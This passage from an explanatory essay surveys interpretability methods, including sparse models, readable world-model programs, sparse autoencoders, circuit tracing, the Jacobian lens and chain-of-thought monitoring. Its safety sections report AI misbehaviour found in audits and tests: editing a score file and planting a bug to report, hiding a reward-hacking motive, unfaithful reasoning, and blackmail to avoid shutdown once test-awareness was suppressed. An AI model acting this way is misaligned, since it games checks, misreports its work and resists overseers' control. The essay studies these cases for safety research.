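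The evidence for the quotation and bracket circuits is still fairly strong, since OpenAI's researchers tested them by hand and used one to predict new errors. The 16-fold average is less certain because it relies on pruning alone. Pruning produced both the dense and the sparse circuits, so some of its bias may cancel out. But a sparse model usually has more nodes than an equally capable dense one, which could give pruning more chances to find an accidental circuit. Drori suggests repeating the comparison with a method designed to find faithful circuits.

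Researchers can also study single weights instead of circuits, which is closer to look-up. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, deleted one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, such as "after a verb of speaking". To test the rule on new text, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this undid at least three quarters of the damage and restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most a quarter.

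About 15 percent of the nonzero weights sampled from OpenAI's sparse model had a short rule for when the weight matters that passed testing reliably. In Drori's sparse model the figure was 9.6 percent, compared with 1.5 percent in a dense model of the same design. Sparse training therefore makes more weights describable, and this evidence doesn't depend on Drori's doubtful pruning step. But about 85 percent of the weights sampled from OpenAI's model, which was designed to be readable, still had no reliable short rule. Some of them may only need a longer one. Even a reliable rule doesn't explain what a weight contributes when it matters.

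Sparser models are more readable only on some measures. Gao and colleagues also tested whether they could replace each activation in a circuit with one of two values, so that every feature was either on or off. This tended to work better in models with more nonzero weights, although those models had larger circuits.

### Bridges to a dense model

Even if sparse models can't reach the frontier, they could still help explain models that do. This would be easiest if both kinds used the same mechanisms. OpenAI's sparse and dense models tend to predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random weights. This similar behaviour could still come from different mechanisms.

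Comparing the mechanisms directly is surprisingly hard. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of a model to predict steps in short logical proofs. They then compared the circuits of a dense version and one with 75 percent of its weights set to zero. Counted by groups of connections, the overlap was low and sometimes close to chance. Counted by attention heads it looked high, but it fell sharply when they broke ties between equally scored heads at random. (The sparse version kept about 100 million nonzero weights, more than OpenAI could keep readable. But it kept one weight in four, and the study didn't try to show that people could read the whole model.)

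OpenAI tries to make sparse and dense models correspond by using bridges. The researchers train a sparse model alongside a finished dense one. Before each attention layer and each layer of neurons, one small network translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates them back. Training rewards accurate translation. The researchers also run mixed models that start in one model and switch to the other partway through, and training rewards these for matching the dense model's predictions.

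A researcher can then find an understandable feature in the sparse model, change it, and translate the change into the dense model. The team did this with a feature for the type of quotation mark. They gave a four-layer dense model text that opened with a double mark and changed the feature to its value for a single mark. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. In a second test, they tried to make the model treat a line beginning with "return" like one beginning with "while", which should end in a colon. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

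The team chose these two features by hand, in one tiny dense model, and calls the results preliminary. The tests show that a translated change can push the dense model in the expected direction, but not that the dense model computes its answer in the same steps as the sparse one. A bridge to a frontier model would also run into the original problem, since the sparse model would have to match everything the dense model does. The team therefore suggests training bridged models only on narrow but important kinds of text, such as cases of deception.

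### Have the limits moved since?

Progress on weight-sparse models like OpenAI's has apparently been limited. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for safety, still describes keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as challenging, and sparse training as much more expensive than ordinary training. Other forms of sparsity have produced more promising results.

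Sparsity can even save computation when readability isn't the goal. According to *When Data Is Scarce* (2026), sparse language models can match dense ones with 8 to 10 times fewer training operations when there is little text and the model has to reread it. Fewer operations don't necessarily take less time on a real chip, for the reasons OpenAI gave. A sparse model also isn't necessarily readable. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) examined an image model that was trained in the ordinary way and then had many of its weights removed. The remaining weights fell into more separate groups, but the circuits for recognising particular kinds of object did not become more separate.

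OpenAI had suggested extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models as one way around this problem. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) made progress on this by approximating each dense weight matrix $W$ as a product $AB$ of two sparse matrices. Each unit between $A$ and $B$ reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so researchers can treat it as part of a circuit.

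They replaced all 48 attention and neuron-layer matrices in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and then adjusted the remaining nonzero weights. The resulting sparse model had a loss of 3.44. A sparse model that they trained from scratch, with the same 27 million nonzero weights, had a loss of 3.45 and needed about 140 times as much text. This large reduction in training text is useful to anyone who wants to explain an existing model. But both models kept about a third of the weights, far more than one in 1,000, and their similar losses don't show how much capability either lost compared with the original. The team also tried the method on a model with 27 billion weights, but replaced only one of its matrices.

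The circuit tests gave another reason to worry about pruning. On two of four tasks, removing the circuit found in the model trained from scratch barely hurt performance or even improved it, so the model evidently didn't need those circuits. The circuits from the factored version of GPT-2 passed this test on all four tasks, since removing them hurt performance.

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) left the weights dense and limited the activations instead. Each layer of the model has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can affect the output at each token. To score a neuron's interpretability, a language model described what seemed to activate it, then used that description to guess which new passages would activate it. The guesses were right 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for a dense model with the same loss. Random guessing would be right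 50 percent of the time.

The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as that dense model. From 35 versions, the researchers fitted the formula

$$L = 1.696\,M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015},$$

where $L$ is the loss, $M$ measures the width of the neuron layers and $K$ is the number of neurons that can be active. Cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3 percent, and making the layers about 2.3 times wider brings it back down. If that held for large models, the interpretability cost would be far below OpenAI's hundredfold minimum.

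There are good reasons to doubt that it would carry over so well. The model has five layers and was trained only on short children's stories. It must still compute all 8,192 activations to find the top eight, which means much of the extra width adds computation. The method also leaves the attention heads dense, and both of OpenAI's best-understood circuits depend on an attention head.

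## Could capable AI be written as readable programs?

Sparse training tries to make a neural network simple enough for people to read. A more radical idea is to keep a system's knowledge outside neural networks, in a readable program. Thane Ruthenis set out a plan for this in September 2025. He wants to build a world model, a body of knowledge about how the world works that people can use to make predictions. It would have no goals and take no actions.

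### What Ruthenis wants to build

The world model in *Research Agenda* has to be powerful enough to get humanity past the dangers of AI, for example by showing how to fully understand neural networks or raise adult intelligence. It also has to be easy to interpret. Ruthenis compares reading it to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook. Finally, it needs a top-down structure that lets a reader quickly find a particular piece of knowledge in a model that contains more knowledge than any person has.

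Ruthenis thinks these properties are compatible because of his argument that compression would uncover the world's structure. The compression process might still write its results in an unreadable code, so he would measure length in a language people can read, such as Python. In effect, the process would minimise

$$\ell_{\text{Python}}(D)+\ell_D(W),$$

where $D$ is a set of definitions written in Python, $W$ is the world model written in terms of those definitions, and $\ell$ is length. This is meant to rule out neural networks. The code that runs a network is short, but every weight counts towards the total, so a billion one-byte weights would add a gigabyte. If the world has a neat structure, there should be a shorter description.

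The main difficulty is that the most compact language for describing the world may be alien to people. Ruthenis accepts that the process might produce such a language, but he expects its shortest definition to build up from Python in small steps, each simple given the ones before. A reader could then trace an unfamiliar term back to ordinary Python and work forwards from there.

One commenter objected that this requires a language in which everything compressible is understandable. Some Python programs are very hard to understand, and the shorter ones are sometimes the worst. Ruthenis replied that he is partly hoping the universe doesn't require such programs. He also expects some "code golf", where squeezing a program into as few characters as possible makes it cryptic, but he thinks practical tinkering can reduce this.

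The objection seems stronger than his reply. An alien vocabulary adds to the length only once, when the process defines it. Suppose it takes a million more bits to define than a human-friendly one, but shortens a world model of a billion bits by 1 percent. That saves 10 million bits, so the process would select the alien vocabulary. The preference for Python matters less as the model gets larger. The shortest next step also isn't always the easiest to follow. Adding a reward for readability would require somebody to define readability, and much of the plan's appeal was that nobody would need to.

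Other commenters doubted that the plan would produce a capable system:

- One, who has published on program induction (the search for programs that explain data), thought the plan needed a revolution in that field or even a complete solution to its central problem. Ruthenis answered that a problem can look impossible with one field's tools and easy with another's. Before cars, travelling at 120 km/h would have seemed to require a revolution in horse-breeding. That is fair, but he has yet to show that he has the equivalent of a car.
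- Another guessed, with huge uncertainty, that readability would cost about four generations of GPT models. A GPT-10's world model, made as clear to us as our own, would then be about as useful as GPT-6.
- Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that a good world model needs an agent to build it. There is no end of things to work out about wrinkled shirts alone, and only a system that wants something has a reason to study one question instead of another. Ruthenis would choose the training data to suit the subject and let a human operator supply the direction. By the research standard of capability, the capable system would then be the operator and the model together.

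Ruthenis argues that earlier attempts to build AI from symbols failed because symbolic structures are hard to improve through small changes, which makes them bad for learning. He wants only the end product to be symbolic and leaves open how to produce it.

### From definition to code

The theory has three unsolved problems. The first is learning a concept from its low-level parts, such as a cell from its molecules. Ruthenis considers the mathematics for this well developed. The second is recognising a known concept in a new place, such as the front page of a newspaper, which describes different things every day. He has ideas about this but no formal statement. The third is sorting raw data into sets of comparable examples, which he had barely started on. This problem is circular, because a system needs sorted examples to learn concepts but needs concepts to sort the examples.

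In a later progress update, Ruthenis divided the whole project into five steps:

1. Define mathematically what a well-structured world model is.
2. Specify an algorithm that produces one from data.
3. Add formal properties that guarantee the algorithm is safe.
4. Find a version that runs in a reasonable time.
5. Write the code.

He thinks the definition is probably the hardest step. He reports very promising progress on it over the previous year and largely expects to finish it within 2027. He puts the chance of having the necessary theory by then at 50 percent, rising to 80 percent by the end of 2028. He expects language models to speed up the second and fourth steps and to do the fifth almost instantly, so the research would be partly automated, with people supplying the central idea.

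Outsiders have little way to check these estimates. Ruthenis says he has no measure of progress to show them. He also says the fourth step could fail if a practical algorithm needs an insight as large as deep learning. He could be missing such an insight without knowing it, just as someone trying to invent modern AI without calculus wouldn't know that calculus was what they lacked. He doesn't expect this, but it's hard to see how anyone could rule it out in advance.

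### World models that language models have written

Other researchers have asked language models to write world models as code. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) did this in *PoE-World* for two Atari video games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, short stretches of a demonstration that was less than a minute long. It wrote hundreds of small programs, each describing one regularity, such as how fast the player climbs a ladder. The system then weighted each program by how well it predicted the demonstration and dropped those with very low weights.

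The program for Montezuma's Revenge was more than 4,000 lines long, and on random frames from the game it predicted the whole next frame correctly only 31 percent of the time. A planner that used it to look ahead reached the game's first reward, a key, in 5 of 9 attempts. A standard neural network method never got the key, even after 20 million steps of practice. At Pong, the readable model lost by 12 points on average, while the neural network won by 17 after the same amount of practice.

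In *One Life to Learn*, Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tried a richer world called Crafter-OO, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights zombies. Their system, OneLife, learned from a single playthrough with no game-specific goals or rewards. A language model explored the game, then wrote a rule for each change it saw. OneLife modelled the game better than PoE-World's weighting method in 16 of 23 test scenarios.

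The absolute scores were low. OneLife ranked the true next state of the game first, usually among about ten candidates, 18.7 percent of the time, compared with 8.5 percent for random guessing. It did better at comparing plans. In three scenarios, Khan and colleagues simulated a good and a bad plan inside the learned model, and it ranked the good one higher each time. Random guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

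The best results come from *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026). It used ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The system has Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic language model, write a Python model of each game and keep notes in English on ideas too uncertain to program. It also counts the effects of each action on each type of object. The games involve no chance, so if the same click sometimes changes a square and sometimes doesn't, the model must be missing some difference between the cases, and the system explores to find it.

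OPINE-World completed 20 of the 25 public games. It scored 78.4 percent on a measure that compares the number of actions it needed with the number people need, while Claude alone scored 1.5 percent. The difference doesn't isolate the benefit of readable code, because the system also added planning, notes and targeted exploration. Without the counts, the score fell to 58.2 percent.

All three systems are very far from general capability. Their worlds have fixed rules and a few kinds of objects. Piriyakulkij and colleagues needed a separate program to pick out the objects on the screen, and had to repair it by hand for each game. OneLife received the complete state of its world as labelled text. OPINE-World wrote its own code for finding objects, but in pictures only 64 pixels wide. Nobody has shown that the method works for ordinary language or the physical world, where it is much less clear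 what the objects are.

### One rule, line by line

OneLife's rule for making a stone pickaxe is typical. In condensed form, it is:

```
if action == "Make Stone Pickaxe":
    if inventory.wood >= 1 and inventory.stone >= 1:
        inventory.wood -= 1
        inventory.stone -= 1
        inventory.stone_pickaxe += 1
```

A reader can see what this rule predicts. A player with one wood and one stone ends up with a pickaxe and no materials, while a player with five wood and no stone gets nothing. A reader can also see that the rule doesn't check for a nearby crafting table, which Crafter requires and which the plans tested by Khan and colleagues build before making tools. The rule therefore predicts that a player could make a pickaxe with no table nearby.

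OneLife's data probably only included pickaxes made beside a table. If so, the rule fits every observation, and checking it against the recorded data would not expose the mistake. Someone who knows the game would notice the missing condition in seconds, and someone who doesn't could still ask whether location matters and test it in the game. A similar gap would be much harder to find in a neural network, because there is no line of code where the condition should appear.

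However, one rule doesn't settle what the whole model predicts. OneLife also wrote two conflicting rules for skeletons. One has them stay where they are, and the other has them move at random. The model combines conflicting rules by

$$p(v)\propto\prod_i p_i(v)^{\theta_i},$$

where $p_i(v)$ is the probability that rule $i$ gives to outcome $v$, and $\theta_i$ is the rule's weight. Suppose a skeleton can stay, step left or step right. The random rule gives each a third, so it cancels out. If the idle rule gives 98 percent to staying and 1 percent to each step, then with a weight of 1 the model predicts staying 98 percent of the time. With a weight of 0.2, the figure is about 56 percent. So a reader needs the weights as well as the rules, and the weights are numbers fitted to data, as in a neural network, though there are far fewer of them.

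### Would millions of rules still be readable?

Length alone might be manageable. At ten seconds a line, one person could read PoE-World's 4,000 lines in about 11 hours. A million rules of 20 lines each would take one person about 28 working years, or a hundred people a little over three months. A company could afford that, and most readers would need to read only the parts relevant to their question.

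Interactions between the rules are a bigger problem. A million rules form about 500 billion pairs, and nobody could check them all. If each rule affected only 50 others, there would be 25 million interacting pairs, and software could list the ones relevant to a given question. Whether a huge program stays readable therefore depends mostly on how well it divides into parts. Ruthenis assumes that the world itself divides well into parts.

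Courtis and colleagues have some discouraging evidence on this. In one of the harder games, they compared several ways of organising the code, using the same observations each time. The tidiest-sounding arrangement, which put every rule in the section for a particular type of object, gave the worst predictions in new situations. The successful programs kept a separate record for each object but worked out many of the effects in shared code, because the objects influenced one another too much to be handled separately. These programs were still easy to revise when one local rule changed, but when a new level introduced new objects, the changes often spread across several types. This was a single small game. I expect the real world to have more of these interactions, though perhaps also more structure to exploit.

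Some readable rules also explain very little. One of PoE-World's rules for jumping gives the player's vertical speed as −6, −7, −4, 0, 2, 6 and 9 over successive frames. Anyone can check those numbers against the game, but the rule doesn't include gravity, and a reader can't tell from it what would happen if the player jumped from a moving platform. A program with millions of such lists would be close to a neural network written out in Python. Names can mislead too. The names "wood" and "stone" came with the game, but a general world model would have to form most of its concepts itself, and readers would depend on whoever named them.

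So people could plausibly look up what most parts of a very large program do. Working out how the parts behave together would be much harder, although people could at least run the program, delete a rule and see what changes.

### When an opaque model is the author

Opaque neural networks wrote all of these programs, but people can check a program without understanding the network that wrote it, just as a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author thought of it. The program must run without the network, and people must know what it should do and be able to examine the cases they care about. The pickaxe rule meets these conditions for anyone who knows the game.

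A model's opacity matters much more if the model keeps working after it has written the program. In OPINE-World, Claude continues to propose experiments, revise the notes and rewrite the code. A person can read the system's current description of the game, but not why Claude tested one idea and ignored another. Much of the system's capability is still in Claude, and the program doesn't make that part interpretable.

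The kind of checking also matters. OPINE-World automatically compares its program with everything it has observed so far, a useful test because it doesn't rely on Claude's opinion. But Courtis and colleagues point out that a program can pass this test and still be wrong about objects the system has never visited. Random testing has a similar weakness. If a rule does harm in one situation in a million, 10,000 random tests have only about a 1 percent chance of triggering it. Reviewers reading the code would find a harmful rule with an obvious condition, but they might miss harm that arises from several rules that each look innocent. An honest author could create such a combination only by accident, but a deceptive one could search for those that reviewers tend to miss.

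Ruthenis's plan has a version of this problem even if no language model writes the world model. His compression process would have to be a very powerful optimiser, and he worries that it could become dangerous or produce something dangerous. He therefore wants mathematical certainty that it turns data into a world model and does nothing else. He has only sketches of how to get this certainty, and he acknowledges that it may require the general theory of agents that his plan was supposed to avoid.

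## How much of today's most capable models can be understood?

Nobody has built a frontier model to be readable, so researchers have to explain one after training. They can study the model's internal activity or read the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but neither gives close to a full account. In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how one of its commercial models reached its answers, and they were satisfied with what they learned on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Newer methods take far fewer resources to use, but they cover only a small part of what a model computes.

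### Splitting activity into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to undo superposition. It takes the list of activations $x$ at one point in a model and rewrites it as a combination of a few features from a dictionary that may contain millions. In a common form,

$$f_i=\max(0,\;e_i\cdot x+b_i),\qquad \hat{x}=\sum_i f_i\,d_i.$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $e_i$ is the direction along which the autoencoder measures it, $b_i$ shifts the threshold, and $d_i$ is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The autoencoder learns the features without a predefined list, through training that reduces the error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ and penalises active features so that only a few are active at once.

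In the earlier example, three features were stored in two neurons. Suppose an autoencoder has found the three directions and uses them both to measure the features and to reconstruct the neurons' activations, with every $b_i$ at zero. If only the first feature is present, the reconstruction is exact, and a researcher sees one active feature instead of a confusing pattern across the neurons. But if the first two features occur together, both measurements are too low, and the reconstruction is half as long as it should be. Real dictionaries make errors of this kind, and they also lack many of the model's features.

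To find out what a feature stands for, a researcher or a language model reads the passages that activate it most and writes a label. These labels can easily be wrong. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers below 100. They could run all 10,000 sums and see exactly when each feature was active. One feature responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, but from text examples alone they had thought it meant "the sum ends in 5". They expect worse mistakes with concepts like refusal, where nobody can test every case.

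Dictionaries also tend to split a concept across several features. The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger dictionaries reconstruct the activations better, but their features are often even more specific.

Researchers can measure what a dictionary of features misses by replacing a model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction of them and checking how much worse the model performs. In 2024, OpenAI did this at a single point inside GPT-4, using 16 million features. GPT-4 then performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. That is a large loss for a replacement at one point, though the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

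### Do the features help?

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations without finding the features that the network uses. If red squares are common in the data, for example, it might learn "red square" as one feature instead of learning "red" and "square" separately, and the reconstruction would usually still be accurate. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of them. Features may be easier or harder to recover from real activations, but this is difficult to check because nobody knows what the true features are.

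A more practical test is whether the features help with a useful task. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training examples. They compared autoencoder features with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. A single feature couldn't fit the training examples. About 20 features together did well on prompts similar to the training examples, but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The linear probe was close to perfect on both and needed much less computation. The team then gave its basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

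In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested the autoencoders' readable features on 113 classification datasets under difficult conditions, such as scarce or mislabelled data, where they expected the features to help most. On average, an ordinary linear probe did better under every condition. They also used autoencoders to find misleading correlations and poor-quality datasets, which looked promising until simple methods achieved similar results.

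I think these results are fairly damaging for autoencoders as detectors. They matter less for the method's original purpose, because a linear probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect, while an autoencoder's dictionary might still find something that nobody thought to label.

### Tracing an answer

A list of active features doesn't show how the model uses them. Circuit tracing tries to show this for one output token at a time. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues developed, the steps are:

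1. Train a readable substitute for the model's neuron layers. Each of its features reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that neuron layer and all later ones. The largest substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
2. Run the original model on a prompt and record which features are active. Wherever the substitute's output is wrong, add a correction, so that the final answer matches the original exactly.
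3. Copy from the original model how much each attention head attends to each token, and hold those values fixed.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. This is $a_s w_{s\to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of the earlier feature and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight between them. The input to a feature is the sum of these contributions.
5. Remove the features and connections that matter least to the answer. By default this removes about nine tenths of the features and corrections, and about 20 percent of the explained behaviour goes with them.
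6. Group related features by hand, name the groups, and test the resulting story by changing those features in the original model.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces, in one example, how Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to make "Austin" a more likely output. A direct path also runs from Dallas to Austin, so the model both works out the answer and uses something like a memorised association.

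Tests in the original model supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". In another case, they found that candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" were active in the model before it started the line that would end in one, which the finished poem could not have shown.

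### What tracing leaves out

The corrections in the second step hide much of the substitute's error. Ameisen and colleagues also ran the substitute without them, keeping only the original model's attention layers. For a small 18-layer model, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of the prompts. The match would probably be better on ordinary text, because the team had left out tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with at least 80 percent confidence. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku would presumably have done worse, because its reconstruction error was 21.7 percent, compared with 11.5 percent for the small model's, even though it had three times as many features.

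Lindsey and colleagues found the traced graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they think they uncovered only a small fraction of the mechanisms. Anthropic says that understanding the circuits for a prompt of tens of words took a few hours of human effort. Each graph explains only one output token, so at three hours a graph, a 1,000-token answer would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work. Most of those tokens wouldn't be worth tracing, but someone would have to identify the ones that are.

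Simpler graphs are easier to read but explain less. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 on a measure of completeness. The default version had 55 nodes and scored 0.70, and a version with 27 nodes scored 0.58.

Fixing the attention heads causes a more basic problem. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature active after that option. It didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, the only interesting part, because that step depends on which tokens the attention heads attend to. They say this limitation makes many of their graphs essentially useless.

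Graphs also omit inactive features, and sometimes those features explain the model's answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default and switch off when a question mentions a familiar name. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher may need to find out why those features were off. But there are tens of millions of inactive features to search, and the team found the "can't answer" features only by comparing prompts about a famous person with prompts about an invented one.

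Finally, the substitute may compute the same answer in a different way. When Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature, the substitute predicted the effects one layer later fairly well, but the errors grew from layer to layer, so its predictions about distant layers were much worse.

Tracing can still give useful evidence about safety. Another team had trained a model to get high scores from reward models, which grade a language model's answers during training, by exploiting their known biases. They had also trained it to hide this motive when asked. One supposed bias was toward poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of 100 cases when the same text wasn't formatted as a conversation. Suppressing this and related features reduced the probability of the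 extra verse from about 48 percent to 12 percent. But the researchers already knew the hidden goal, and finding one that nobody suspects would be much harder.

All these figures are from March 2025, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is now an old model. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since reproduced and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools.

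### Words the model is ready to say

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which introduced the Jacobian lens, a way of looking inside its models that requires far fewer resources. The lens turns a model's activations at a given point into a ranked list of words that those activations make the model more likely to say, either immediately or later.

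To build the lens, the team calculated how a tiny change in the activations $h_{\ell}$ at layer $\ell$ would affect the final activations $h_{\text{final}}$ at the same and later tokens. They averaged the result over tokens and over 1,000 texts:

$$J_{\ell}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_{\ell}}\right].$$

To read new activations, a researcher multiplies them by $J_{\ell}$ and applies the model's usual final step, which scores each word in its vocabulary. Averaging matters because the effect on a single text depends partly on what the model is doing with a concept there, whereas the average mostly reflects the general tendency to say the word.

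When the team asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in the lens although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unspoken middle step like this, swaps produced the intended new answer 70 percent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. So the lens often finds something the model uses, whereas a linear probe alone can't establish that the model uses what it finds.

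About 25 of the words are meaningfully active at once, and together they never account for more than 10 percent of the variation in the model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues use the name "J-space" for the part of the activity that such small sets of words can describe. The J-space influences some tasks more than its size suggests. When the team split Claude's representation of a concept into its J-space part and the remainder, the J-space part held only 6 to 7 percent of the variation. Yet when they swapped this part, the intended new word appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the remainder.

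To find out what the model can do without the J-space, the researchers repeatedly removed the ten most active word directions. The strongest version reduced accuracy on questions with a hidden middle step to almost zero. The model also became much worse at translating and writing sonnets, but it judged sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Anthropic accepts that most of what a model does, including recalling simple facts and using correct grammar, doesn't involve the J-space.

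The difference is clearest with a passage in Spanish. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently also had information about the language outside the J-space, and the lens doesn't show how it used that information.

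The J-space may be the most useful part to read for safety, because planning a new deception presumably requires flexible reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might not need such reasoning. The lens also has trouble with concepts that have no single-word name, and a list of words doesn't show how the concepts relate. For example, "user", "deceive" and "assistant" could describe either party deceiving the other. Some lists make no sense, and most are unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. However, the basic method is easy to try, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

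Other methods translate activations into whole sentences. One inserts the activations into a prompt and has the model itself describe them. Another trains a separate model to answer questions about the activations. A natural-language autoencoder trains one part to describe the activations in text and another to reconstruct them from that text, so a description that leaves out too much gives a poor reconstruction. Sentences can express relationships that a list of words can't, but these methods take more compute, and Gurnee and colleagues think they carry a greater risk of invented details. For example, a description might call the user "a frustrated student" when the activations contain only the frustration. The reconstruction could still be good, so the reader would have no reason to doubt that the user is a student.

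### Interpretability in safety assessments

The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, its developer's published safety assessment, describes a case in which a tester gave the model fabricated search results about Anthropic. The model ignored them and made up different findings. The answer alone didn't show whether the model had believed the results and concealed them. When Gurnee and colleagues later applied the Jacobian lens to the case, they found the words "fake", "injection" and "fraud" where the model was processing the search results. The model had apparently taken the results for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through planted text, which helps explain why it invented other findings.

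The team also examined cases from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but instead edited the file containing the system's score. "Manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model typed the false values. In another, after failing to find a bug, the model decided to plant one and report it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared when it changed course, and "fake" appeared before it had written anything about deception.

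A careful reader of the records could have found the false score and the planted bug without the lens. The lens mainly adds evidence about whether the model recognised what it was doing, which helps distinguish deception from an honest mistake. It could also help auditors find suspicious places in very long records. But these examples were selected, so we can't use them to estimate how often the lens would miss a problem or raise a false alarm.

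A more important use is to check whether a model's behaviour in tests reflects how it would behave outside them. One test puts Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never did so in 180 trials, but in 71 percent of them it wrote that the situation was a test. Gurnee and colleagues then removed the directions for words such as "fictional" and "scenario". The model then mentioned a test in only 3 percent of trials and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or 7 percent. Its perfect record had therefore depended partly on recognising the test, though it still refused in the great majority of trials, often on ethical grounds.

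I think this is the strongest contribution so far, because a behavioural test alone could not have shown whether the model behaved well only because it recognised the test. The researchers needed only a few directions that they could name and remove, which is far short of a full understanding of the model.

### Written reasoning as a second route

A chain of thought can be read without special tools. It is also part of the model's computation, because each token the model writes becomes input for the tokens that follow. If a problem has too many steps for the model to work out before writing anything, it has to write down some intermediate results. The J-space experiments support this. Removing the most active word directions reduced performance on school maths problems much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. The written steps evidently replaced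 some of the internal ones.

However, training doesn't ensure that each written step describes the computation that produced it. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku maths problems along with an answer that the user claimed to have found. When the problem required the square root of 64, the model calculated 8 whatever the user suggested. On a harder problem, it worked backwards from the suggested answer and chose intermediate values that would lead there, though the text looked like an ordinary calculation. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the reasoning changed to reach the new answer.

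Reasoning like this is unfaithful, but it can still be informative. An auditor could compare the answers the model gives to different suggestions, or check its arithmetic. A chain of thought can also omit most of a model's computation and still contain important information, such as a plan to edit a score file. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for, roughly, how well someone who reads the reasoning can predict important properties of the model's behaviour. Monitorability is enough for detecting problems, but explaining how the model reached its answer requires faithfulness.

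Keeping reasoning readable may require more computation. In December 2025 OpenAI's researchers compared models at different levels of reasoning effort and found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. A developer could therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, which could match its capability and be easier to monitor but would use more computation in total. For example, if the large model uses 4 units of computation per token and needs 1,000 tokens, while the small one uses 1 unit per token and needs 6,000, the small model uses 6,000 units per problem instead of 4,000. That is 50 percent more computation for equal capability, far less than the hundredfold increase required by weight-sparse training. But there may be no smaller model that can match a frontier model by reasoning for longer.

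The same researchers found that most leading models could be monitored fairly easily, though not perfectly, and that reinforcement learning (training by reward) had not made monitoring much harder at the scale used then. This was encouraging because developers were using more and more reinforcement learning. But in September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability had fallen in its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Developers can't assume that this low-effort way to understand models will work as well on later ones, so they need to measure monitorability again for each model.

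### Which kind of understanding does each method give?

Of the four meanings of "interpretable" in the opening section, nobody can claim the most demanding, simulation, for any of these models. For the other three, I would place the methods as follows:

| Method | What it mainly offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Detection | Needs examples of the problem in advance |
| Sparse autoencoder | A rough and incomplete form of look-up | Features may not be the ones the model uses |
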